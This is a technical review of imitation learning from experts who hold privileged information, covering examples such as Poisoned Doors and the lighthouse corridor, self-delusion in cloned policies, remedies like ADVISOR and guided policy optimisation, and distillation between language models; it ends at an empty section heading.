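The best imitator does worse than a player who picks a door at random, because the random player sometimes tries the locked door, which wastes a turn but does no harm. As the number of doors grows, the imitator's expected reward falls towards −2.

A player that can't tell the doors apart should enter the code. The code never changes, so a player could learn it, but it has ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so a random guess has a 1 in 59,049 chance of being right. The demonstrations don't help, because the expert had no reason to open door 1. In experiments, the imitation methods earned −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. Reinforcement learning alone did better, earning 0, even though it never found the code.

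### A corridor with the goal at one end

The learner has no way to find out what the expert knows in Poisoned Doors, but it can do so by exploring in another example, which Weihs and colleagues call the *lighthouse*. A corridor runs from position −N to N, and the goal is at either end with equal probability. The learner starts in the middle, sees i cells in each direction, and remembers what it has seen. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight there.

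A good policy for the learner is to pick a side and walk until the end comes into view, then carry on if the goal is there and turn round if not. The imitator instead moves left or right with equal probability at each step until it can see an end. Its observations until then are the same in both possible worlds, but the expert's label is *left* in one and *right* in the other. Seeing either end reveals where the goal is, and the imitator then heads there directly.

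A random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average to get within sight of an end, whereas walking straight takes N − i. From there, the goal is N steps away on average, because it is equally likely to be at the near end or the far one. For a corridor with N = 10 and a view of one cell in each direction, this gives:

| Policy | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Expert | 10 |
| Best policy for the learner | 9 + 10 = 19 |
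| Imitator | 81 + 10 = 91 |

The learner's limited view accounts for 9 of the 81 extra steps. The other 72 come from imitating an expert that never had to find the goal.

Weihs and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version, with the goal in a random corner of a square grid. They varied how far the teacher and the student could see, and trained 25 students for each combination. Students who could see as far as their teacher came close to the best possible result for that range. Students whose teacher could see even slightly farther than they could did much worse, though the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst students.

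### Experts that never need to look

Experts with privileged information don't demonstrate how to get it. Looking around, asking, testing and listening take time or effort, and an expert that already knows the answer gains nothing from them. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of an old puzzle. Treasure worth 10 is behind one of two doors, and a tiger, worth −100, is behind the other. A player can listen before opening a door, which reduces the reward by 1. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens, so the imitator opens a door at random. Its expected reward is −45, before any discount for delay. If listening always reveals the tiger, a player who listens once gets 9.

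The missing action may be one the expert would never consider. Vuorio and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to pick fruit from people, who reach for a piece that looks ripe and leave it if it feels hard. The robot has no sense of touch. It could turn the fruit on the branch to look at the other side, but people don't do this, so the demonstrations don't contain it.

Asking the expert for more labels doesn't solve this problem. Weihs and colleagues put the learner in a dark 25 by 25 grid with a light switch it could use from anywhere. The expert was a shortest-path program that was unaffected by the darkness, so its label was always the next step of the route and never the switch. With the lights on, imitation earned 0.88 out of 1 when the obstacles were lava and 0.96 when they were walls. In the dark, it earned 0 with lava and 0.11 with walls, even though the switch would have kept the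 lights on for good. The imitation methods tested included DAgger, which collects expert labels for the states the learner reaches. The small score with walls is probably luck, because bumping into a wall only wastes time, while touching lava ends the episode.

The demonstrations also leave out the caution that a learner without the expert's information needs. The code in Poisoned Doors provides no information, but it is the safe choice for a player who doesn't know which door is which. The same problem arises in the hospital scheduling simulation from *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation*, Gawas and colleagues' review, where the most urgent patients arrive late in each episode. The expert that knew all future arrivals almost never had to turn one of them away, and it turned away the fewest patients overall. A scheduler without that knowledge has to keep some places free in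 case urgent patients arrive. The expert never has to guess how many, so its choices are a poor guide to how many places the scheduler should keep free.

An expert missing the same information as the learner has to search, so researchers can test whether search in the demonstrations matters. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model that steers a robot from video to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as possible in a limited number of steps. One expert knew the position of every object and planned the best route between them. The other knew the rooms it had visited and which kinds of room tend to contain which objects, but not what was in rooms it had yet to enter. Both experts provided the same number of demonstrations in the same simulated homes. The table shows the share of reachable objects found in ten new homes.

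| | 150 steps | 400 steps | 800 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows every position | 91.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Expert that has to search | 45.7% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Model before this training | 28.3% | 35.5% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Student of the expert that knows | 28.3% | 45.0% | 58.6% | 65.5% |
| Student of the expert that searches | 31.6% | 58.0% | 64.5% | 72.7% |

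The expert that knew the positions performed better than the one that didn't, but its student did worse at every step budget. At 150 steps, where knowing the positions helped the expert most, its student did no better than the model had before training.

This fits the averaging result, but it is not a clean test because the two experts also differed in how they divided up the task and how they moved. Meher and colleagues say that separating these causes would take two more experts. If hidden information were the whole explanation, we might expect the students to differ most at 150 steps, where the experts differed by 45.6 points. The students differed by only 3.3 points there, and by 13.0 at 400 steps. Each student's margin of error is about 7 points, so only the 400-step difference is large on its own. Both students also fell far short of their experts. At the two longest budgets, over 90%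 of the better student's forward moves were over ground it had already covered, which looks like a problem with memory.

### Can a trace reveal the hidden fact?

A trace often records the fact that the expert relied on, as the sweeping robot's target point did. This helps when the learner can estimate the fact from its observations, as the robot could from its camera image.

When the observations don't contain the fact, the learner can only guess it. Let p(x | o) be the share of traces x among the demonstrations in which the learner observed o. With unlimited data, procedure cloning generates a trace with this probability and then an action with probability p(a | x, o). Adding up over all traces gives

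Σ_x p(x | o) · p(a | x, o) = p(a | o) = π̄(a | o)

This is the same average that plain behavioural cloning learns. Traces can make it easier to learn, but they can't improve on it. In Poisoned Doors, a trace might read "the prize is behind door 3", followed by the action of opening door 3. The learner would write that sentence a third of the time, whatever was behind door 3, and its expected reward would still be −2/3. It would also have learned to state as fact something it cannot know.

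The observations may also hint at where the prize is without settling it. Suppose that one unlocked door has a scratch, and that this door holds the prize 80% of the time, while each of the other two holds it 10% of the time. The average policy opens the doors in those same proportions, so it finds the prize with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, and its expected reward is 0.64. Always opening the scratched door would earn 1.2 on average. A trace would help here by showing that the position of the prize matters, which gives the learner a reason to notice the scratch. An engineer who reads the trace can also see which sensor the learner is missing.

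### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

A cloned policy with memory could discover hidden facts as it acts, but it can also wrongly treat its own past actions as evidence about them, because in the training data every action came from an expert who knew those facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *self-delusion* and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so an observer who sees the expert reach for box 1 can correctly conclude that the prize is there. A model trained on these demonstrations makes the same inference from its own actions. It picks a box at random and, if it picks box 1, predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half.

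Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the past action and r for what the learner observed afterwards. The two ways of updating a belief about θ are

chosen by the expert: P(θ | a, r) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(r | θ, a)

chosen by the learner: P(θ | do(a), r) ∝ P(θ) · P(r | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and do(a) is standard notation for an action that somebody set without knowing θ. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. It is evidence about θ only when the expert chose the action, because the learner acts without knowing θ.

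This mistake does no harm when there is only one choice, because the box is already open, but it becomes harmful when the learner has to choose again. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated game with five options, where the same one is correct throughout an episode. After each choice, the player gets a signal of right or wrong that is sometimes false. As a worked example, suppose the options are buttons, the expert presses the correct one 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and the signal is true 75% of the time. The learner picks its first button at random, button 1, and the signal is "wrong".

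| | Button 1 is correct | Any one of the others is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the expert presses button 1 | 96% | 1% |
| Chance of the signal "wrong" | 25% | 75% |
| Belief if the expert made the press | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Belief if the learner made the press | 7.7% | 23.1% |

The cloned policy uses the third row, so it most likely presses button 1 again. Each repeat multiplies the odds of button 1 against any other button by 96, while another "wrong" signal only divides them by 3, so the learner becomes more certain of button 1 with every failure. In the simulations of Swamy and colleagues, learners caught in this way were still repeating their first choice after 2,000 steps and succeeded in one episode in five, no better than chance.

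If the signal were true 99.9% of the time, each "wrong" would divide the odds by 999, and the learner would soon move on. In this example, the behaviour flips when the signal is about 99% reliable. Swamy and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries, where a slight change in the settings made cloning fail completely. They also found that cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, since a careless expert's choice is weaker evidence.

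Giving a cloned policy more memory can therefore make it worse. Swamy and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot whose expert knew the target speed, while the learner could only tell whether it was running too fast or too slow. Adding the last five time steps to the input lowered behavioural cloning's score. DAgger, whose training data include the learner's own actions, showed no such drop. Engineers working on self-driving cars have also seen policies repeat their last action in steering, braking and acceleration.

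The error can't occur when the learner can see the fact the expert used, because the past action adds nothing to what it knows. Ortega and colleagues note that the learner can often infer the fact from its observations, which limits the damage.

In the lighthouse corridor, the imitator's behaviour depends heavily on where the labels come from. The wandering imitator trained on positions from all over the corridor, reached by every kind of path, so its past moves were not evidence of anything. A policy cloned only from the expert's own walks would have seen only unbroken runs to the left or to the right. If it remembers its moves, it takes its first step at random and then continues in the same direction. Half the time it reaches the wrong end, and no demonstration shows the expert turning round there.

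## When is an expert with privileged information still worth imitating?

Engineers often train robots and self-driving cars in simulation to imitate an expert that sees more than the learner, despite the failures described in the last section. The simulator already tracks the position of every object, so the extra information takes no extra work to collect. An expert that has it learns quickly and can then label as many situations as the learner needs. The approach works well when the learner can usually infer the expert's extra information, and less well when the environment keeps changing at random.

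### Learning to act before learning to see

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, argued for this approach using simulated city driving. A network that learns to drive from camera images has to learn to recognise what is on the road and how to respond to it at the same time. They separated these tasks by first training a privileged driver whose input was a map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians in front of the car. It learned by behavioural cloning from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. This driver then became the expert for a second network, which received only the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command.

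Copying the privileged driver, which is itself a copy of the autopilot, works better than copying the autopilot directly. One reason is that a map is easy to edit. Shifting or rotating it produces examples of a car that has strayed from its lane, without anyone having to drive badly to record them. The privileged driver can also label any situation that the camera network gets into, which makes DAgger possible. It labels each image for every navigation command at once: turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane.

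The camera network was the first to complete every route in the original benchmark of CARLA, a driving simulator. That benchmark ignores collisions and red lights, but the network also beat the previous best result by 18 percentage points in dense traffic on a stricter benchmark. The imitation gap was probably small here, because the camera captured most of what the map showed unless another vehicle blocked the view.

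*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (September 2026) uses the same approach with a learner whose view is worse. A robot pushes objects aside until its gripper can pick up a target, but its arm blocks the camera while it pushes. The expert always knows where every object is, while the learner sees only the objects that the arm leaves visible. The learner does have a memory, and before the first push it receives the path that the expert took in a simulated copy of the scene.

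| Method | Success in 511 simulated scenes |
|---|---|
| Expert, which sees everything | 96.7% |
| Learner, cloning followed by DAgger | 90.7% |
| Learner, cloning only | 66.7% |
| Replaying the expert's simulated moves without looking | 43.4% |

Much of the benefit came from the expert's ability to label new states. With 26,373 labels each, a learner trained on states that learners had reached succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for one trained on states the expert had reached. Even with 111,555 labels, the second learner succeeded only 78.8% of the time.

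In 40 trials on a real robot, the learner succeeded 90% of the time and the expert 95%, a difference of two trials. But the expert took 193 seconds per trial and the learner took 67. To see the whole scene, the expert had to pull its arm out of the camera's view about 17 times per trial. Imitation was therefore worthwhile even though the expert could have done the job itself.

### Is the two-stage method faster?

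In *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two-stage method with reinforcement learning from images on 16 simulated control tasks. To make the comparison fair, they let the reinforcement learner use the true state too, but only in its *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The critic guides the policy during training and is not used afterwards, so the policy itself never depends on hidden information.

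The two-stage method did much better on hard tasks, which Mu and colleagues defined as those where reinforcement learning needs more than 4 million steps even when given the true state. On easy tasks it did about as well or slightly worse. Where both methods worked, it usually took less time on the same hardware, though it did not clearly need fewer simulator steps. Mu and colleagues suspect that the noisy training signal from trial and error makes it hard for a network to learn to interpret images.

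The earlier *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) reported a less favourable result for imitation. A learner that used DAgger to copy an expert with the full state improved faster at first than a reinforcement learner with a privileged critic, but it levelled off at a lower performance, even though the comparison left out the time spent training the expert.

A privileged critic can also give credit for looking around, which a privileged expert never demonstrates. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses privileged information in this way, with no expert to copy. It estimates how good an action is from both the true state and the learner's history, and argues that the usual training method cannot learn such an estimate from the history alone.

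### How much can the learner work out?

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied when imitating a privileged expert can compete with reinforcement learning. Their analysis starts from the learner's *belief*, which is the probability of each possible true state given everything it has observed and done. Write b(s) for the belief from the full history and b_L(s) for the belief from only the last L steps, starting with every state equally likely. They define two errors for each moment of a task:

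decodability error = E[ 1 − max_s b(s) ]

belief contraction error = E[ Σ_s | b(s) − b_L(s) | ]

The *decodability error* is the chance that the learner's best guess about the true state is wrong. The *belief contraction error* measures how much the learner loses by forgetting everything before the last L steps. It is small if old uncertainty soon stops mattering.

To see how they differ, suppose a sensor reports which side of a hidden coin is up and is right 90% of the time. In one version somebody tosses the coin only once, at the start, and in the other before every reading. The belief contraction error in the table is for a learner that remembers only the latest readings from a very long history.

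| Readings | Tossed once: decodability error | Tossed once: contraction error | Tossed every time: decodability error | Tossed every time: contraction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.36 | 10% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.10 | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.03 | 10% | 0 |

If the coin stays put, each reading adds to what the learner knows, and the learner soon becomes almost certain which side is up. If somebody keeps tossing the coin, the learner loses nothing by forgetting old readings, but it can never be more than 90% sure.

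Song and colleagues prove that if the total reward for a task lies between 0 and 1, a perfect imitator with full memory falls short of the expert's reward by at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over all steps. These errors add up to about 0.28 for the coin that stays put, however long the task lasts, but for the coin that changes, their sum grows by 0.1 at every step.

Song and colleagues prove similar results for a more general model in which each observation identifies the true state except with probability δ, when it can be misleading. If the hidden state changes in a deterministic way, a version of DAgger with unlimited data and a memory of L steps loses at most an amount of order δ plus

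2H · √S · (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the length of the task and S is the number of states. With δ = 1%, each extra step of memory multiplies the second term by about 0.28.

If the hidden state changes at random, no such guarantee is possible. Song and colleagues construct a process like the changing coin, in which the expert takes a different action in each state. However long the learner's memory is, the probability that its behaviour departs from the expert's grows in proportion to δH until it reaches a constant. Their guarantee for reinforcement learning still holds here and improves as L grows, but the training time grows exponentially with L.

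The guarantee for reinforcement learning compares the learner with the best policy available to it, while the guarantee for imitation compares it with the expert, which no learner can match here. So the theorems alone don't show that reinforcement learning will do better, but the example of the coin that changes shows how it can. Suppose the learner is rewarded for naming the side that is up. Reinforcement learning finds the policy of always naming the side the sensor shows, which is right 90% of the time. A perfect imitator copies the odds instead, as with the scratched door in *Poisoned Doors*, and names the side the sensor shows only 90% of the time. It is therefore right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

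### A walker, a dog and a humanoid

Song and colleagues then ran experiments with a simulated walker that has to run, and a simulated dog and humanoid that have to walk. The expert trained on the true state. The learners saw only the last three images, and trained by cloning, DAgger or reinforcement learning without privileged information. The reported training times for cloning and DAgger include the expert's training.

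Without random disturbances, DAgger performed best on all three bodies and improved faster than reinforcement learning. Cloning kept up with DAgger on the walker but did worse on the dog and the humanoid. Song and colleagues then added random noise to every motor command, at three strengths, and gave the learners two, three or four images. As the noise grew, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. Extra images did not help DAgger. They sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though training took longer.

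The experiments also bear on whether cloning errors grow with the length of a task. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert's policy. In these experiments the images hid part of the state, so the learner could not represent that policy, and cloning got markedly worse as the tasks grew from 50 to 450 steps. DAgger also got worse, but to a lesser degree. Some of the error people attribute to drift may therefore come from missing information, as the hospital scheduling study also suggested.

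The results agree with the theory, but the evidence that the theory explains them is weaker. To estimate belief contraction, Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the true state from two to five images and compared them with one that used ten. More images made only a modest difference, and motor noise had little effect on the estimate. The estimate also did not predict where reinforcement learning would do well. Reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible performance with the dog, which had the largest estimated error.

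### An expert that allows for mistakes

An expert trained for the learner's own conditions is not always the best one to copy. Song and colleagues trained dog and humanoid experts at five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and had learners copy each expert in an environment where the level was 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the learner's environment had no noise.

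This is probably because noise makes an expert choose more similar actions in similar states. Suppose a robot must place its foot between 0 and 10 cm in one state and between 1 and 11 cm in another, and the learner can't tell the two states apart. An expert with perfect control might choose 0 cm in the first state and 11 cm in the second. A learner that picks one of those positions at random will be wrong half the time. If noise can shift the foot by up to 5 cm, the expert has to aim for the middle of each range, at 5 cm or 6 cm, and either position works in both states.

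The decodability error can overstate the problem, because the learner only needs to predict the expert's *action*, and it may be able to do so without knowing the state. Too much noise would remove the effect, because no position would then be safe. Song and colleagues regard the method as a proof of concept.

### Imitate where possible, use reward elsewhere

Weihs and colleagues, who proved that imitators average over what they can't see, also proposed a remedy called ADVISOR. It trains the learner on a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, and sets the mixture separately for each state:

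loss(s) = w(s) · imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) · reward loss

w(s) = e^(−α · d(s))

The imitation weight w(s) comes from a helper network trained to predict the expert's action from the learner's observations. The distance d(s) measures how far its prediction is from the expert's action. The weight is 1 when the prediction is perfect, and α sets how quickly imitation gives way to reward as d(s) grows. In *Poisoned Doors*, the helper gives each of the three unlocked doors a probability of one third, while the expert gives one door a probability of 1, so d is ln 3. With α = 4, the imitation weight falls to 1/81.

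| Task | Imitation | Reward only | Both, other combinations | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned Doors*, reward | −0.59 | 0 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Dark grid with lava, reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Dark grid with walls, reward | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Going to a given point in a home, success | 76.7% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Finding a given kind of object, success | 13.6% | 31.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

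In *Poisoned Doors*, ADVISOR achieved the highest expected reward possible without the expert's knowledge. It also learned to use the light switch that the expert never touched. On the more realistic task of finding an object, its main advantage was learning faster. After a tenth of the training, it succeeded 22.7% of the time, against 11.1% for reinforcement learning alone, but by the end it was slightly behind.

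ADVISOR gains little when the learner can rarely predict the expert's actions. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. It did well when the learner saw the full state. When they hid part of the state, ADVISOR treated the expert as impossible to imitate and fell back to plain reinforcement learning, which wasted the effort of training the expert.

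Guidance that adapts to the learner's uncertainty can also easily respond to the wrong kind. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, trained a simulated car with guidance from a driver that saw all nearby traffic. Five networks predicted what the learner would observe next, and the guidance became stronger when they disagreed. With half of the other cars hidden at each step, the guidance dropped to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. The networks had learned to predict the visible cars, and their disagreement could not show that others were missing. Reducing the guidance at a steady rate gave an average score of 116.5, compared with 89.2 for the adaptive method and 75.2 for no guidance, though with only three runs of each.

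Haklidir's method gives more guidance when the learner is uncertain, which makes sense if the learner lacks experience. ADVISOR instead gives less guidance when the learner can't predict the expert, which makes sense if the learner lacks information. ADVISOR's measure should also be less likely to mislead, because it compares the helper with an expert that does react to the hidden cars.

### Adapt the expert to the learner

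Another remedy is to change the expert until the learner can imitate it. Warrington and colleagues proposed this in 2021 with asymmetric DAgger, which trains the expert and the learner together. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that this requires an expert that the engineers can modify and train from scratch, so it doesn't work with an expert that is already fixed.

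Guided Policy Optimization, the method that Li and colleagues propose, has the same requirement. It repeats four steps: the expert, which they call the guider, acts to collect data; reinforcement learning improves the guider; the learner imitates it; and the guider returns to the learner's policy so that it never gets far ahead.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. It is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. An expert that knows the position always opens the correct door. Its imitator opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, although always opening the left door would earn 1.

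Suppose the guider and the learner start by opening each door half the time. Because the left prize is worth twice as much, reinforcement learning changes the guider's behaviour about twice as much when the prize is there. The guider might now open the left door 60% of the time when the prize is on the left and 45% when it is on the right. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, so it copies the average, 52.5%. The guider then resets to 52.5% in both cases, and the next round moves the learner further to the left. Imitating an ordinary expert wouldn't teach the learner that one prize is worth more, but here it learns this through the size of each update.

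Li and colleagues prove that, under idealised updates, the learner changes as if reinforcement learning had trained it directly. In their view, the guider helps by making training easier, since it handles the noisy reward signal with full information and the learner only has to imitate it. In practice, they keep the guider within a set distance of the learner instead of resetting it completely, and they also train the learner on the reward.

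On simulated robots with hidden joint speeds and noisy sensors, their method generally beat reinforcement learning with a privileged critic. Methods that relied on a separately trained expert did well on only two of the robots and got worse quickly as sensor noise increased. Their method also did best on most of 15 memory games. It did worse than plain reinforcement learning on one game that requires remembering many cards, because the learner's memory failed and the guider got too far ahead for the learner to catch up.

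### Infer what the expert wanted

All these remedies need a reward, which may not exist for a task like picking fruit. The Bayesian method of Vuorio and colleagues instead infers a reward from the demonstrations, assuming that the expert usually chose actions with high value given the hidden facts. It then finds the policy that earns the most of this reward on average when the learner doesn't know those facts.

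Since the expert never looks for information, the engineer has to estimate the penalty for doing so. The estimate can be rough. In the puzzle with the tiger and the treasure, listening with a penalty of c earns 10 − c, which beats guessing (−45) for any c below 55. The true penalty is 1. The estimate matters more when the learner can mishear. In the experiments, a lower assumed penalty made the learner listen more and find the treasure more often. But when the estimate made listening as rewarding as the treasure, the learner never opened a door.

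The remedies differ a good deal in what they require beyond recorded demonstrations:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| DAgger | An expert that can label any state the learner reaches |
| Copying an expert trained with extra noise | The same, plus a reward and a simulator for retraining the expert |
| ADVISOR | A reward, practice in the environment, and usually an expert that can label new states |
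| Asymmetric DAgger and Guided Policy Optimization | A reward, the true state during training, and an expert that can change |
| Bayesian method | A simulator, a list of features that make up the reward, a list of places to look for information, and an estimate of what looking costs |

A simulated expert can meet most of these requirements, but a human expert can't be retrained and soon tires of labelling. The Bayesian method is the closest fit in the table for an engineer who has only recordings of people and no reward. Vuorio and colleagues have tried it only on small puzzles and grid worlds, where they gave the learner the exact rule for updating its beliefs about the hidden facts.

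## What is lost when one language model imitates another?

Language models often train on text that other language models wrote. If that text contains only the teacher's answers, the student misses the reasoning behind them, much as a cloned policy misses a planner's search. If the teacher had already read the solution, the student is imitating a privileged expert. (Work on language models usually calls the expert the teacher and the learner the student.)

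### Training on actions or on written reasoning

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same teacher's work with and without its reasoning. The tasks require many calls to software tools. In Travel Planner, a model plans trips that meet a traveller's requirements, and in the retail part of τ-Bench, it serves a shop's customers. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model whose reasoning anyone can read. The researchers then trained some students further with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The table shows success on new tasks, averaged over three runs.

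| Student and task | Untrained | Actions | Reasoning and actions | Actions, then RL | Reasoning and actions, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, travel | 0% | 2.4% | 6.4% | not tested | 12.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, retail | 0% | 0.7% | 15.2% | not tested | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, travel | 17.6% | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, retail | 5.0% | 15.2% | 12.4% | 17.6% | 23.3% |
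| Qwen3-8B, travel | 23.6% | 29.8% | 26.0% | 31.3% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 3.4% | 12.8% | 16.5% | 23.5% | 29.1% |

The Llama student learned almost nothing about retail from actions alone. The Qwen students already reasoned fairly well, and after imitation alone, neither actions with reasoning nor actions alone was consistently better training data. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen students that had trained on the reasoning were ahead in all four comparisons, by nearly 6 points in retail. Results varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the size of that lead is uncertain. In the Countdown results, search traces were similarly most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning.

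Training on written reasoning can help a model even when the reasoning reaches the wrong answer. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on about 17,000 long reasoning traces. Training on traces with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2%, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more damage. The traces with wrong answers were still about the right problem, unlike the swapped A* traces in the maze experiments. A model that can already do the mathematics may mainly need to learn when to check its work and try something else. Wrong steps would probably do more harm if the model also had to learn the mathematics from the traces.

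### When the provider hides the reasoning

Some providers show only a summary of their model's reasoning, along with the answer or action. An outsider can still record every tool call and its result, which gives ordinary state-action pairs. The summary may add the main steps of the plan, but it can leave out failed attempts.

Penaloza and colleagues found a way to use DeepSeek's actions without its reasoning. Their method, π-Distill, runs one model in two roles. The teacher receives a hint made from a successful DeepSeek run, while the student receives only the task. The teacher writes its own reasoning leading to the actions in the hint, and a reward shows whether the result was correct. The student therefore learns from reasoning produced by a model of its own size.

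Write π_T for the model with the hint, π_S for the model without it, and R for the reward. The two training objectives, both to be maximised, are

J_teacher = E[R] − β · KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

J_student = E[(π_S / π_T) · R] − β · KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

Both averages are over runs that the teacher generates. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The first objective trains the model to use the hint while keeping its behaviour close to what it would do without it. The second raises the probability that the model assigns to the teacher's successful runs when it has no hint. Training maximises α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student, where α sets the balance.

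| Training of Qwen3-8B | Uses DeepSeek's reasoning | Travel | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | No | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Actions, then reinforcement learning | No | 31.3% | 23.5% |
| Reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| π-Distill, three settings of α | No | 40.7% to 44.1% | 29.7% to 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 itself | | 45.0% | 51.3% |

The hidden reasoning was not essential for this student. On travel planning, the student came close to a teacher more than 80 times its size, though it stayed far behind in retail. With Qwen3-4B, π-Distill beat training on the reasoning at all three settings of α in travel but only one in retail. These figures use the best of several kinds of hint, which gave π-Distill more chances to do well.

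On seven sets of search questions unlike the training tasks, the 4B student did best after training on DeepSeek's reasoning, while the 8B student did better with π-Distill at two of the three settings. Penaloza and colleagues conclude that a smaller student depends more on the teacher's written reasoning.

The hints contained the full tool calls, only the tool names, or the model's own summary of the run. In retail, tool names alone worked best when training used only the student's objective. Penaloza and colleagues attribute this to how little such a hint changes what the model does. Full calls can also include facts the student hasn't looked up yet, such as an order number.

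### A teacher that has read the solution

*On-policy self-distillation* uses a similar pair of roles but lets the student do the writing. Zhao and colleagues introduced it for mathematics in early 2026. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the method and describe its steps:

1. The student reads a problem x and writes an attempt y, token by token. The original version stops after 1,024 tokens.
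2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, reads the problem, a reference solution c and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position t, it gives a probability to every token v that could come next.
3. A loss compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's.
4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the loss, and the teacher stays as it was.

In symbols, with π₀ for the frozen copy and π for the student,

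q_t(v) = π₀(v | x, c, y₁…y_(t−1))

p_t(v) = π(v | x, y₁…y_(t−1))

loss = average over t of Σ_v q_t(v) · log(q_t(v) / p_t(v))

The gradient for each token's score is proportional to p_t(v) − q_t(v), the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. Training therefore raises the scores of tokens that the teacher rates higher than the student does and lowers the others. As in DAgger, the teacher labels states that the student reached, but here each label gives probabilities for about 150,000 tokens, and the teacher is no more capable than the student.

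On-policy self-distillation takes little compute, because the attempts are short and the teacher can score all positions at once. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared 50 steps of it with 50 steps of reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. Self-distillation took 0.7 to 2.2 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took 114 to 280. With Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 37.1%. With the 4B and 8B models, self-distillation lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

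Penaloza and colleagues also tested a version that adds a reward, again with hints made from DeepSeek's actions. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B scored 37.5% on travel planning and 27.3% on retail, better than with reinforcement learning alone on both.

### A step the student has no grounds to take

Consider the problem of finding a whole number x for which

x³ − 10x² + 3x − 154 = 0

No negative number works, and any positive whole-number solution must divide 154, so the candidates are 1, 2, 7, 11, 14, 22, 77 and 154. The solution is 11. Suppose the student has listed the candidates and written "Try x =". Nothing yet favours any of them, so suppose it gives each a probability of 12.5%. The teacher has read the solution and gives 11 a probability of 93% and each of the others 1%.

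The loss above makes the student more likely to write 11, although nothing it has written supports that choice. In the next problem the right candidate will be a different number, so the student can't learn which number to write. But it may learn to name a single candidate without testing the others. If it names one at random, it will be right one time in eight, whereas if it tests them in order, it will get −160, −180, −280 and then 0, and find the solution on the fourth try.

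This resembles the averaging seen when an expert knows a hidden fact. Here, however, the problem determines the answer, so a student could in principle match the teacher by testing all eight candidates in a single pass.

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, found such shortcuts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After training, its answers sometimes referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its input. Zhang also measured the probability that the teacher assigned to tokens to which the student assigned little. This probability rose towards the end of an attempt and was higher when the reference solution was longer.

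The training still helped despite the shortcuts. Imitating a teacher that had the full solution raised the average score over seven tests in mathematics, code, science and medicine from 58.2 to 67.9, while fine-tuning directly on the solutions raised it only to 62.4.

### Does the teacher need the right solution?

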